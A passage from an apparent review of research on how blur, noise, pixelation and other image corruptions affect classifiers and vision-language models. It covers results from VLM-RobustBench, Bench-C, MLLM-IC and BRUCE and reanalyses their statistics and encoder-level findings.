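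The selection also makes ImageNet-A scores rise unevenly with ImageNet accuracy. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet score close to chance on ImageNet-A, while above that level each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 extra points on ImageNet-A.

For the video collections, experts checked that the object was in the frame, matched its label and was not very blurry. This excluded unrecognisable frames, which are useless as tests, but it also removed many of the images on which a blur test should be informative. Blur and pixelation still predicted robustness best on these frames, perhaps because video is often softer and more heavily compressed than still photography, though Taori and colleagues did not measure frame quality.

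Image quality seems to vary little in ImageNet compared with other properties of the photographs. In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had people compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs with three typical pictures of the same category and mark what was different. The 16 options included pose, background, size and lighting, but not blur or noise. Annotators could also describe the main difference in a word of their own, and none of the 20 most common words concerned blur or noise. Pose and background each differed in around 80% of the photographs.

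Low correlations on these collections therefore reveal little about dim or shaky photographs.

### The replies from Hendrycks and colleagues

Hendrycks and colleagues used the Flickr photographs to answer an early version of Taori and colleagues' paper. On those photographs, models ranked in almost the same order under simulated blur as under real blur. The eight versions of ResNet-50 left after excluding the adversarially trained one have similar accuracy on sharp photographs, and controlling for that accuracy raises the correlation between simulated and real blur from 0.96 to 0.97.

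Their other results agree with those of Taori and colleagues. DeepFashion Remixed, a collection of clothing photographs, varies the size of the garment, the viewpoint, the zoom and how much of the garment is hidden. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 77.6 out of 100 on familiar conditions and 55.1 on the changed ones. DeepAugment, which greatly improved ImageNet-C scores, raised these to 79.7 and 56.3, so the gap between them hardly changed.

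Taori and colleagues responded by testing the DeepAugment models on ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues' collection of drawings, toys and other renditions, but not on the blurry photographs. A ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix was 10.2 points above the trend on ImageNet-R and 0.1 below it on ImageNetV2. Across all the models with special training or extra data, robustness to corruptions had a correlation of 0.35 with robustness on ImageNet-R. The correlation was 0.76 among those whose special training was not adversarial, so the choice of models can affect the result as much as the choice of images.

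### Corruptions that measure the same thing twice

In *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Laugros and colleagues (2021) asked whether a better selection of corruptions would predict robustness to natural shifts more accurately. They selected corruptions using the overlap score from *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers.

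The score measures how far training on one corruption protects against another. For a model $m$ and a corruption $c$, let $R_c^m$ be accuracy on the corrupted images divided by accuracy on clean ones. Train one network with corruption 1, an identical one with corruption 2, and a standard one with neither. The overlap is

$$O=\max\left\{0,\ \frac12\left(\frac{R_2^{m_1}-R_2^{\text{std}}}{R_2^{m_2}-R_2^{\text{std}}}+\frac{R_1^{m_2}-R_1^{\text{std}}}{R_1^{m_1}-R_1^{\text{std}}}\right)\right\}.$$

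Each fraction is the benefit of training on the other corruption divided by the benefit of training on the one being tested. In Vasiljevic and colleagues' results, for example, training on defocus gave 60% of the possible improvement on camera shake, and training on camera shake gave 82% of the possible improvement on defocus, so the overlap is about 0.71. The score is 1 for identical corruptions and 0 when training on either corruption gives no benefit on the other.

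In ImageNet-C, the blurs, the noises, pixelation and JPEG compression overlapped significantly. This makes the benchmark lopsided, because noise, blur and pixelation alone make up eight of its fifteen corruptions. DeepAugment lowered the average corruption error by 22 on those eight and by 10 on the other seven. ANT, which trains on difficult noise, lowered it by 21 and 5 respectively.

Two further corruptions, a plain border covering the edges of the picture and a plain square covering part of it, did not overlap with any in ImageNet-C. DeepAugment raised the corruption error from 53 to 60 for the border and from 63 to 72 for the square. The border crudely imitates bad framing, the most common flaw in the VizWiz photographs, and the square crudely imitates a finger over the lens.

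Laugros and colleagues sorted 40 corruptions into six families by overlap, then measured how much accuracy 21 models lost on different selections of these corruptions and on natural test sets. Selections that represented the families evenly were better predictors of the losses on the natural sets. It makes sense that varied selections did better, since the natural sets include sketches and objects at odd angles. For someone who only cares about missed focus, adding corruptions from other families could just as easily make the test worse.

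### How the choice of measure changes the correlation

Laugros and colleagues correlated raw losses of accuracy, whereas Taori and colleagues first subtracted the part predicted by ordinary accuracy. Four invented models show how much this difference can matter. The expected values represent the trend among ordinary models.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
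| Corrupted photographs | 22% | 33% | 48% | 67% |
| Expected on corrupted | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% |
| Natural shift | 46% | 58% | 68% | 80% |
| Expected on natural shift | 45% | 57% | 69% | 81% |

Accuracy on corrupted photographs has a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy on the natural shift. The drops in accuracy from ordinary photographs have a correlation of 0.89 (38, 37, 32 and 23 points on the corruptions, and 14, 12, 12 and 10 on the natural shift). Effective robustness on the two tests has a correlation of exactly zero (+2, −2, −2 and +2 on the corruptions, and +1, +1, −1 and −1 on the natural shift).

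All three figures are correct. Someone choosing among these models by corruption score would pick D, which is the best on the natural shift, but they would also pick D using the scores on ordinary photographs. Effective robustness shows whether the corruption test adds any information beyond those ordinary scores.

Taori and colleagues report that an earlier study by Gu and colleagues found correlations near 0.95 between models' robustness to colour changes and their robustness across video frames. When Taori and colleagues controlled for ordinary accuracy and used more carefully cleaned videos, they found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5. One network trained on changes in colour saturation lost 1 point of accuracy when the saturation changed, while an ordinary network lost 12. On video, the saturation-trained network lost 18 points and the ordinary network lost 19.

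A more recent study had a more favourable result. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. The models' average scores on ImageNet-C's corruptions at the middle severity correlated at 0.759 with their scores on real driving scenes at night and in rain, snow and fog. The same caution applies because these are raw scores, so some of the correlation may only mean that generally better models score higher on both.

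A corruption's name also does not reliably indicate which real condition it predicts. Simulated snow tracked real snow closely (0.867), although the pictures look different to a person. Simulated fog tracked real fog much less closely (0.349) than simulated frost did (0.680). The study made no such comparison for blur or noise, because the real scenes were grouped by weather and time of day.

### Models trained on web-scale data

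In Taori and colleagues' study, only extra training data improved robustness on several natural shifts, and it didn't do so consistently. Some networks trained on a billion Instagram pictures scored about 1.5 points above the trend on ImageNetV2, while one trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection scored 0.2 points below it. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues likewise found that more data raised accuracy across their 16 kinds of variation and that robustness training made no significant difference.

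These studies mostly cover networks from before CLIP. Among newer models, ordinary accuracy can be a much worse predictor of results on real captures than it was on ImageNetV2. In Baek and colleagues' studio tests, OpenCLIP-h and DINOv2-g were almost equally accurate on the original pictures but differed by 17 points on photos of the reflecting pictures taken with automatic exposure. Ordinary accuracy therefore leaves far more variation for a corruption test to explain, but two models are too few to show whether it would, and bad exposure may account for much of the difference.

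Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, are more optimistic than Taori and colleagues about robustness carrying over from one shift to another. They evaluated over 100,000 models using 26 methods, from simple image alterations to large pretrained models used without further training. A model that improved on one shift tended to do well on others, and simple alterations of the training images gave the best overall results on both synthetic and real-world datasets. However, their shifts include unfamiliar types of image combined with misleading cues from training, such as a background that usually accompanies one category, which are quite different from blur. A more direct test would be to correlate scores on synthetic blur with results on photographs that are really blurred, across CLIP-type models with ordinary accuracy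 held constant.

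## Controlled tests on vision-language models

A vision-language model can answer a question correctly without using the image. If the question is what colour the grass is, "green" is a good guess from the words alone, however blurred the image is. Testers therefore have to know how much a model relies on the image before they can tell how much blur harms its performance.

VLM-RobustBench, by Saxena and colleagues, measures this with two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMBench mostly asks about what a picture shows, while MMMU-Pro has harder exam-style questions on subjects such as economics and pharmacy. The pictures are changed in 49 ways. Of these, 42 come in three severities and seven are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down, which gives 133 settings. The version of the paper at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, covers 15 models from five families, including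 OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The figures below come from an earlier version, which covers 11 open models and gives detailed results for each. Unless stated otherwise, they are for the nine models that answered with a single letter: three sizes of Qwen3-VL, three of InternVL3.5, two of Molmo2, and Gemma-3-12B.

If $A$ is accuracy, the visual gain (VG) and the relative corruption error (RCE) of a corruption $c$ are

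$$\mathrm{VG}=A_{\text{clean}}-A_{\text{no image}},\qquad \mathrm{RCE}_c=\frac{A_{\text{clean}}-A_c}{\mathrm{VG}}.$$

The average visual gain was 46.7 points on MMBench but 11.9 on MMMU-Pro. A corruption that lowers the score by 5 points therefore removes about 11% of what the picture contributed on MMBench and 42% on MMMU-Pro.

### What blur, noise and lower resolution cost

Saxena and colleagues applied Gaussian blur of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 pixels. The mildest blur and the mildest Gaussian noise had almost no effect. The noise raised average accuracy on MMBench by at most 0.2 points, and the blur raised it on MMMU-Pro by less than half a point. Even at the highest level, neither blur nor noise was among the five most harmful changes for any model on MMBench, so each lowered Qwen3-VL-30B's accuracy by at most 5.7 points.

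Even the strongest Gaussian noise here (0.10) is mild by ImageNet-C's standards, so these results don't show that the models are robust to noise. VLM-RobustBench's shot noise is much stronger. Its settings are 25, 10 and 5, which in ImageNet-C's code would be the average number of photons for a white pixel. If they mean the same here, the noise at medium brightness has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5/25}=0.14$ at the lowest level and $\sqrt{0.5/5}=0.32$ at the highest. The "low" shot noise is then stronger than the "high" Gaussian noise over much of the picture.

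The table gives the average loss on MMBench, in percentage points, at the highest severity.

| Change | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Molmo2 | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 5.1 | 12.4 | 5.6 | 12.9 |
| Downsampling to 15% | 4.9 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Pixelation at 20% | 6.1 | 13.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| Upsampling by 6 | 28.7 | 30.6 | 33.5 | 32.1 |

Strong noise lowered the performance of InternVL3.5 and Gemma more than twice as much as that of Qwen3-VL. Pixelation lowered performance more than downsampling did in every model family, although it kept more of the original detail (20% of the pixels along each side, compared with 15%). This is probably because pixelation also adds sharp-edged squares that were not in the scene, whereas a downsampled image, which the model's own software enlarges smoothly, only loses detail.

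### The odd result for enlarged images

On MMBench, upsampling hurt every model more than any other change in the benchmark. The reason is unclear, because enlarging a picture removes nothing from it. Gemma 3 normally resizes every picture to 896 × 896 pixels, so a sixfold enlargement followed by that resizing should give the encoder nearly the same input as before. Yet Gemma lost 32 points when pictures were enlarged and only 9 when they were reduced to 15%, which destroys most of the fine detail.

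Saxena and colleagues blame interpolation artefacts, which they think upset the statistics of the small patches that an encoder works on. A simpler explanation is that the program enlarges the picture and then crops it back to its original size. Their list of settings gives the enlargement factors (1.5, 3 and 6) and the word "interpolation", but doesn't mention cropping either way. With a crop, the factors would leave 44%, 11% and 3% of the picture. The pattern of losses fits this quite well:

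- The loss grows steeply with the factor. For Qwen3-VL it is 2.3 points at 1.5, 13 at 3 and 29 at 6.
- All nine models lose about the same amount at the highest level, between 26 and 34 points. Shot noise separates the families much more. Models should suffer alike when the answer is no longer in the picture.
- Accuracy stays about 16 points above what the models achieve with no picture at all, which a small piece from the middle could plausibly provide.

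Very large images might cause other problems in models that accept variable sizes, because they produce more patches than usual, but that wouldn't explain Gemma's result. If the program does crop, this result shows the effect of bad framing, the most common flaw in blind people's photographs, and not the effect of resolution.

The paper's main conclusion depends partly on the upsampling results. Saxena and colleagues call the models "semantically strong but spatially fragile" and recommend training on more resampled images. They count a loss of more than 10 points as catastrophic, and 58 combinations of model and setting lost that much on MMBench. Upsampling accounts for 18 of the 58, including all nine at the middle severity. Some of the other spatial changes are also awkward as tests because they can change the right answer. Mirroring a picture swaps left and right, so a model that correctly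 describes the mirrored picture would be marked wrong on a question about position.

### How much of the severity mismatch is chance

The paper also reports that how severe a corruption looks is a poor guide to its effect. In 30.2% of the sequences from low to high severity on MMBench, and 56.1% on MMMU-Pro, at least one step up in severity made a model more accurate. These results are still subject to chance in which questions were included. Saxena and colleagues argue that sampling variance can't be the cause because they fixed the random seeds, but fixed seeds only ensure that a second run gives the same result.

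The size of that luck follows from the answers that changed. Let $h$ be the share of questions that go from right to wrong under a corruption and $g$ the share that go from wrong to right. The loss is $h-g$, and for $n$ questions its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{h+g-(h-g)^2}{n}}.$$

The paper gives $n$ as 869 for MMBench and 532 for MMMU-Pro, a fifth of each set. The published scores fit 853 and 324 instead. InternVL3.5-14B's accuracy of 42.0% on MMMU-Pro, for instance, is impossible with 532 questions, since 223 right answers would be 41.9% and 224 would be 42.1%. At low severity, the average $h$ and $g$ are 1.79% and 1.05% on MMBench, and 2.16% and 1.74% on MMMU-Pro. The standard errors are then about 0.6 and 1.1 points. A mild corruption would have to cost a model more than 2 points on MMMU-Pro before anyone could be confident that it did harm. (With 532 questions the standard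 error would be 0.9.)

Chance alone can produce many reversals. If a corruption has no real effect at any level, its three losses fall in random order. Only one of the six possible orders rises steadily, so 83% of such sequences would count as reversals, or slightly fewer with ties. If only the highest level has a real effect, the low and middle levels would be in the wrong order half the time.

On MMBench, the loss was 1 point or less in 25% of cases at the highest severity and in 48% at the middle one. Treating these small losses as no effect at all gives

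$$0.25\times 83\% + (0.48-0.25)\times 50\% \approx 32\%,$$

slightly more than the 30.2% that Saxena and colleagues found. The same calculation for MMMU-Pro gives about 47% of the reported 56.1%, and with a standard error above 1 point, luck would also reverse many of the small real differences. This is rough, because some of the small losses are surely real. Still, nearly all of the reversals on MMBench could be chance, and they are poor evidence that severity doesn't matter.

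Glass blur is an exception, doing less harm at higher levels. It shuffles nearby pixels and blurs the result, as if the scene were behind frosted glass. Gemma lost 10.7 points at the low level, 8.2 at the middle and 5.5 at the high, and the average losses for Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 also shrank from low to high. These differences are too large and too regular to be chance. The only setting listed for glass blur is the width of the blur, which rises from 0.5 to 1.3. If the amount of shuffling stays the same, a wider blur smooths over the shuffled pixels, so the "high" level may be the gentlest.

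### Robustness from not using the picture

Qwen3-VL-4B has a relative corruption error of −6.8% on MMMU-Pro, which taken literally means that damaging the pictures helped it. Its flip rates put the average improvement at about 0.4 points, or between one and two questions out of 324. Dividing 0.4 points by 6.8% gives a visual gain (the accuracy the model gains from having the picture) of only about 6 points, so very small changes in accuracy become large percentages. Saxena and colleagues also describe two image changes as truly adversarial because each lowered this model's accuracy by more than its entire visual gain. The drop was 7.4 points in both cases, which left the model with about four fewer correct answers than it had with no picture.

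Comparing the same model with and without written reasoning is more informative. Saxena and colleagues tested two Qwen models in "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before they answer. The average losses given below for the ordinary versions are calculated from their flip rates.

| Model | MMBench, clean | Average loss | MMMU-Pro, clean | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 2.2 points | 31.5% | −0.4 points |
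| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 89.3% | 1.8 points | 43.5% | 2.5 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 2.8 points | 35.2% | 0.6 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 91.1% | 3.0 points | 50.0% | 3.8 points |

On MMBench, reasoning made little difference to accuracy or to how much accuracy fell when the images were altered. On MMMU-Pro, it raised accuracy by 12 to 15 points, so the models had more accuracy to lose. The worst alteration lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 8.9 points and its Thinking version's by 23.1. The ordinary versions look robust on these questions mostly because they seldom got the answer from the picture, so a small loss is a good sign only if the model scores well on unaltered images.

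Relative robustness, which R-Bench uses, is the share of its clean accuracy that a model keeps when images are degraded. Like the similar score that Pathak and colleagues corrected, it can make a weak model look more robust than it is. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, report this score for 13 open models. Emu3-Chat fell from 35.2% to 31.1%, keeping 88% of its accuracy, while Qwen2.5-VL fell from 66.7% to 55.2%, keeping 83%. If every question had four options, guessing would score 25%. Counting only accuracy above that level, Emu3-Chat lost 40% and Qwen2.5-VL lost 28%, which reverses their order.

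### Whether degraded images can improve the answers

Several papers report that models sometimes answer better from a moderately degraded picture than from the original. Sui and colleagues call this the visual quality paradox, a name they take from a 2025 paper by Xing and colleagues. The gain can be real, for example when mild blur before careless downscaling prevents false stripes. But testing many settings on small test sets will also produce gains by chance. If twenty corruptions had no effect and each result had an independent standard error of 1.1 points, the best of the twenty would show a gain of about 2 points.

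False gains can also arise because every corrupted score is compared with the same clean score. If chance lowers a model's clean score by, say, half a point, nearly every harmless corruption will seem to help. This may be why three quarters of the settings "improved" Qwen3-VL-4B on MMMU-Pro. The 133 comparisons share one baseline, so they are far from independent.

Sui and colleagues tracked individual answers, which makes their data better for testing the paradox. Their benchmark, Bench-C, applies 19 corruptions at five severities to 849 multiple-choice questions, chosen from 4,000 in six existing benchmarks. To choose them, they had three small models (Moondream2, InternVL3-1B and Ovis2-1B) answer corrupted versions, then kept questions whose answers varied and which added variety to the set. This selection makes differences easier to detect but, as they acknowledge, also makes the losses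 larger than they would be on ordinary questions.

| Clean picture | Corrupted picture | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 39.9% |
| Right | Wrong | 12.0% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.8% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 43.2% |

Corruptions changed answers from right to wrong 2.5 times as often as from wrong to right. All 13 models lost accuracy on average, from 4.0 points for Falcon2-VLM to 11.5 for Qwen2.5-VL.

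The corrections look a lot like guesses. Averaged over the models, 23.8% of answers changed. Of all answers, 12.0% went from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right, which leaves about 6.9% that went from one wrong option to another. Wrong answers that changed therefore became right about 41% of the time (4.8 out of 4.8 + 6.9). This is slightly better than the 33% expected from switching at random to one of the three remaining options, perhaps because the right option was often already the model's second choice.

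This would also explain why, as severity rose, results improved on questions originally answered wrong and worsened on those originally answered right, a finding that Sui and colleagues call counterintuitive. Stronger corruption changes more answers, and when a wrong answer changes, it becomes either the right one or another wrong one. Sui and colleagues also interpret the improvement as instability.

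They also measured confidence. A model's scores for the options can be turned into probabilities that add up to 1, and the mismatch between confidence and correctness is

$$C=\big|\,r-p_{\max}\,\big|,$$

where $r$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the chosen option. When an answer stayed right, $C$ rose by 0.019 on average, so confidence fell by about 2 percentage points. When a right answer became wrong, $C$ rose by 0.679. Before the change $C$ was $1-p$, and afterwards it was $p'$, so $p+p'=1.679$. The average confidence in the right answer before and the wrong answer after was therefore 84%. These probabilities aren't well calibrated, but a user who hoped that a blurry picture would at least make the model hesitate would often be disappointed.

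From $C$ and the spread of the probabilities, $S$ (0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when the options are equal), Sui and colleagues build a robustness alignment score. With Δ for the change caused by a corruption and $[x]_+$ for $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise, it is

$$\mathrm{RAS}=-\Delta C-[\Delta C]_+[-\Delta S]_+-[\Delta S]_+[-\Delta C]_+.$$

The two products penalise a model when it becomes more certain but its confidence matches correctness less well, and when it becomes less certain but the match improves. Sui and colleagues present the score as a different signal from accuracy, and it can be one for individual answers. Across the 13 models, however, a model's average score has a correlation of 0.97 with its average change in accuracy, so the score adds almost nothing when choosing a model.

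### Blur up to the limit of human recognition

The blur in VLM-RobustBench stops at 2.5 pixels. Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025) went further in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*. Their benchmark, MLLM-IC, tests 34 abilities under 40 types of corruption. For corruptions with no natural upper limit, they set the highest of five severities at the point where people could only just recognise the image. The table shows results for some of the models they tested on a smaller version with 50 questions per ability, averaged over the corruptions in each group.

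| Model | Clean | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% | 65.3% | 71.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.7% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 73.1% | 61.7% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o | 70.5% | 53.6% | 63.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 66.6% | 58.1% | 60.2% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 27.7% | 27.2% | 29.5% |

Blur was the most harmful of the nine groups on average, and it did more harm than noise to ten of the eleven models. Noise had been the greater problem for the early classifiers that Dodge and Karam tested. GPT-4o lost the most to blur, 16.9 points, and fell behind LLaVA-1.5, which it had beaten on clean pictures. The clean scores would have misled a developer choosing between those two models for blurry photographs. MiniGPT-4 scored close to chance throughout, and its 1.8-point gain from noise again shows how easily the paradox can appear.

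Qiu and colleagues are among the few to compare their synthetic blur with real blur. They applied simulated motion blur to 4,913 sharp photographs from RealBlur, a dataset that pairs sharp photographs with real blurred ones. The Fréchet Inception Distance from the real blurred photographs was 15.9 for the simulated blur and 22.9 for the sharp photographs. They conclude that synthetic corruptions approximate real ones faithfully.

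That seems too generous, because the simulated pictures were still 69% as far from the real ones as pictures with no blur at all. Part of that distance may come from a mismatch in strength, since the simulation used only one severity of motion blur. The distance also does not measure how a model answers questions, and Parmar and colleagues found that changing the resizing software alone can move it by several points. It would be more useful to ask a model the same questions about the real and the simulated pictures. Qiu and colleagues plan to add questions about photographs with real blur and noise.

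### Newer commercial models

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are old by now. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *BRUCE*, tested more recent commercial models on chemistry and mathematics questions. They blurred the pictures with σ from 1 to 4 pixels, and also lowered the contrast, cropped to the centre and rotated by up to 20 degrees. They report the average of all four changes, so the effect of blur alone isn't available. In a separate test they removed more and more of the picture from one side. These are the results on chemistry questions from ScienceQA:

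| Model | Clean | Average of the four changes | Parts removed from one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 87.2% | 84.2% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 80.3% | 70.0% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 85.1% | 84.0% | 42.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.5% | 43.6% | 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 58.0% | 53.5% | 18.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | 39.4% | 39.4% | 46.9% |

Drawing conclusions about Claude or Gemini from this would be unwise. Claude Opus 4.7 was 10 points more accurate with parts of the picture missing than with the whole picture. On another set, MMJEE, it answered none of the questions correctly with clean images but 13.6% with parts of the images missing. Rehman and Shafique repeated the run, got zero again, and reject an implementation error as the explanation, but a repeated run would reproduce a fault in the program. Removing half of a chemistry diagram shouldn't make the question answerable,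 whereas a difference in how the program extracted or cut off the answers could easily produce this result.

The samples also appear to be very small. Most models' published percentages are consistent with 46 questions on MMJEE and 94 on ScienceQA. Gemini's 58.0% on ScienceQA isn't possible with 94 questions, so it may have been tested on a different selection. On MMJEE, Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score rose from 13.0% to 17.8% when the pictures were degraded, a gain of about two questions. LLaVA-NeXT scored the same on clean and degraded pictures in two of the three sets, which would happen if it chose the same answer letters regardless of the picture.

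GPT-4.1's 5-point loss on ScienceQA is at least plausible, but it amounts to four or five questions. These models all have stronger successors, and the results give no indication of how much blur or noise would lower the successors' scores.

### Reading text

Multiple-choice scores average over questions that need very different amounts of detail, and reading small print needs a lot. The blur formula gives a rough idea of how much letter size matters. Suppose the strokes in small print repeat every 4 pixels. Gaussian blur of 2.5 pixels, the strongest in VLM-RobustBench, leaves less than 0.1% of their contrast. If the photographer stands four times closer, the strokes repeat every 16 pixels, and the same blur leaves 62%. Downsampling to 15% has a similar cut-off. It loses strokes spaced 4 pixels apart but shrinks a 16-pixel spacing to 2.4 pixels, just above the 2-pixel minimum that an image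 can represent.

Since downsampling to 15% lowered the models' MMBench scores by only 5 to 10 points, most of the benchmark's questions can't depend on small print. The loss is likely to be much larger than this average when a model has to read receipts or medicine labels.

*Analysing the Robustness of Vision-Language-Models to Common Corruptions* (Usama, Asim and colleagues, 2025) tested reading separately from questions about objects, using 19 corruption types from ImageNet-C. Blur and snow impaired reading the most. The selection of questions for Bench-C also suggests indirectly that corruption impairs reading. When Sui and colleagues kept the questions whose answers varied most under corruption, the share about web pages, maps and charts rose, while the share about the general content of a picture fell. In the MLLM-IC tests, going from the mildest to the strongest blur lowered DeepSeek-VL's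 accuracy by 25% on recognising objects and their parts, compared with 17% on spatial relations.

In *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models Across Distribution Shifts and Augmentations* (2024), an early study of three multimodal models, a Gaussian low-pass filter, which blurs the image, caused the largest drop of any image change. The study used general questions about photographs and computer-generated shapes, so small text can't be the only reason blur does harm. VLM-RobustBench points the same way, though only weakly. Averaged over all 133 settings, MMBench questions about image style and comparisons of attributes lost the most (5.3 points each), compared with 4.8 for those on diagrams and other structured combinations of pictures and text. Many of the settings change colours, which would naturally affect questions about style, so this average is a poor guide to what blur does to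 a page of text.

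## Where in a multimodal system the damage occurs

When a vision-language model misreads a blurred menu, the fault may lie in any of four places. The software that resizes the photograph may have removed the letters. The vision encoder may have turned legible letters into uninformative vectors, or the connector may have dropped detail that the encoder kept. The language model may have received usable vectors but still answered from the words of the question. A benchmark score doesn't show which part failed, although a low visual gain suggests the model is mostly guessing. Researchers therefore test the parts separately, or replace one part and keep the rest.

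### One photograph through two designs

LLaVA, an open vision-language model, often uses a CLIP encoder that accepts only 336 × 336 pixels. If the photograph of the menu is 1,344 × 1,344 pixels, the software shrinks it to a quarter of its width and height and cuts it into 576 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. A native-resolution encoder such as Qwen2.5-VL's can take the photograph at full size, which gives 9,216 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. Other models cut the photograph into 16 tiles of 336 × 336 pixels without shrinking it and encode each tile separately, so blur and noise reach the encoder at the same strength as in the native-resolution design.

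The table shows what reaches each encoder if the fixed-size design shrinks images by area averaging. The percentages are the contrast left in the letter strokes.

| In the full-size photograph | Fixed size, 336 pixels | Native resolution or tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, σ = 2 pixels | 0.5 pixels | 2 pixels |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| Strokes every 12 pixels, sharp | 84% | 100% |
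| The same strokes, blurred | 48% | 58% |
| The same strokes, downsampled to 25% | 84% | 84% |
| The same strokes, downsampled to 15% | lost | lost |
| Strokes every 6 pixels, sharp | lost | 100% |
| The same strokes, blurred | lost | 11% |

The fixed-size design averages away most of the noise, and downsampling to 25% does it no harm because its own software would have discarded the same detail. Blur reduces the contrast of large strokes by the same proportion in both designs, but only the native-resolution encoder receives the small strokes. If a question depends on them, blur can turn that model's right answer into a wrong one, while the fixed-size model was already wrong without blur. A test that counts how many right answers become wrong would then rate the native-resolution model as less robust, even though it received at least as much of the lettering in every row.

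*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* compared SmolVLM2-500M, which has a fixed-size SigLIP encoder, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B compressed to 4-bit weights. It predicted that blur would harm the fixed-size encoder more. The test used 100 images that both models had answered correctly, and the paper then repeated it on two uncompressed Qwen models.

| Model | Sharp images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
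| SmolVLM2-500M | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 4-bit | 100% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 16-bit | 97% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 16-bit | 81% | 77% |

The fixed-size model lost no more than the native-resolution one, so the result doesn't support the hypothesis, but it doesn't rule it out either, because the statistical range for each of the first two losses runs from 0 to 7 points. The blur was also milder than its nominal σ of 2, because the program cut the kernel off two pixels from the centre, reducing its actual spread to about 1.3 pixels. Some of the images came from a captioning test that accepted any caption sharing one content word with the reference, which a model can easily manage with a blurry picture.

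*Edge Reliability Gap* also attributes 3 points of blur sensitivity to 4-bit compression, but the difference may have nothing to do with compression. The compressed and uncompressed 7B models were equally accurate on the blurred images. They differed only on the sharp ones, where the compressed model scored 100% because the selection left out every image it got wrong. Its score could therefore only fall when the images were blurred.

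A larger input may also change what an encoder learns to rely on. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024) compared seven pairs of CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet at a smaller and a larger input size. In every pair, the model with the larger input relied more on texture and less on shape. For ViT-L/14, the share of decisions based on shape fell from 47% at 224 pixels to 41% at 336. Blur removes texture first, so higher-resolution encoders could be more sensitive to blur, though this comparison didn't test it.

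### What corruption does to the encoder's vectors

Once the image is inside the encoder, researchers can measure the damage without asking the model any questions. Bao, Deng and He (2025), in *Mint*, took the vector that CLIP produces for each image and measured two kinds of spread. If $z_i$ is the vector of image $i$, $\bar z_c$ the average for class $c$, $\bar z$ the overall average, $C$ the number of classes and $N_c$ the number of images in class $c$, then

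$$V_{\text{between}}=\frac1C\sum_c\|\bar z_c-\bar z\|^2,\qquad V_{\text{within}}=\frac1C\sum_c\frac1{N_c}\sum_{i\in c}\|z_i-\bar z_c\|^2.$$

A classifier works best when the vectors of images from different classes are far apart and those of images from the same class are close together. Bao and colleagues measured the spread between classes and within classes for the small photographs of CIFAR-100, both clean and altered with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at five severities. For every corruption, both kinds of spread shrank as severity rose, so the vectors of corrupted images became more alike whatever the images showed.

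Across the 76 settings, the spread between classes correlated with accuracy at 0.98. Some of this is expected, since both fall as corruption gets stronger, and the total spread also correlated with accuracy at 0.94.

The decline in both values at once is more informative. CLIP scales every vector to length 1, so anything that corruption adds leaves less room for the rest. Bao and colleagues model a vector as a mixture of four parts: features that identify the class, with squared strength $m$; irrelevant content such as the background, $a$; a shift common to all corrupted images, $d$; and a random disturbance that differs between images, $n$. At severity $s$,

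$$V_{\text{between}}=\frac{m}{m+a+s^2(d+n)},\qquad V_{\text{within}}=\frac{a+s^2n}{m+a+s^2(d+n)}.$$

If $m=a=4$, $d=6$ and $n=2$, the spread between classes and the spread within them are both 0.5 without corruption. At $s=1$, they fall to 0.25 and 0.375. Without the common shift ($d=0$), the spread within classes would instead rise to 0.6. The observed shrinkage within classes therefore suggests that the vectors of noisy pictures have moved in a shared direction, as if part of each vector described the noise. The formulas assume that the four parts are separate inside the encoder, which may not be true of real features.

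Stronger evidence comes from changing the encoder. Mint, the method that Bao and colleagues propose, treats CLIP's own guesses as provisional labels and adjusts the normalisation layers (which rescale the signals inside the network) to push the predicted classes apart. It also moves each class's text vector towards the average of the images assigned to it. These are the accuracies at the highest severity:

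| | Gaussian noise | Defocus blur | Pixelation | All 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C, CLIP ViT-L/14 | 27.4% | 34.6% | 53.5% | 39.6% |
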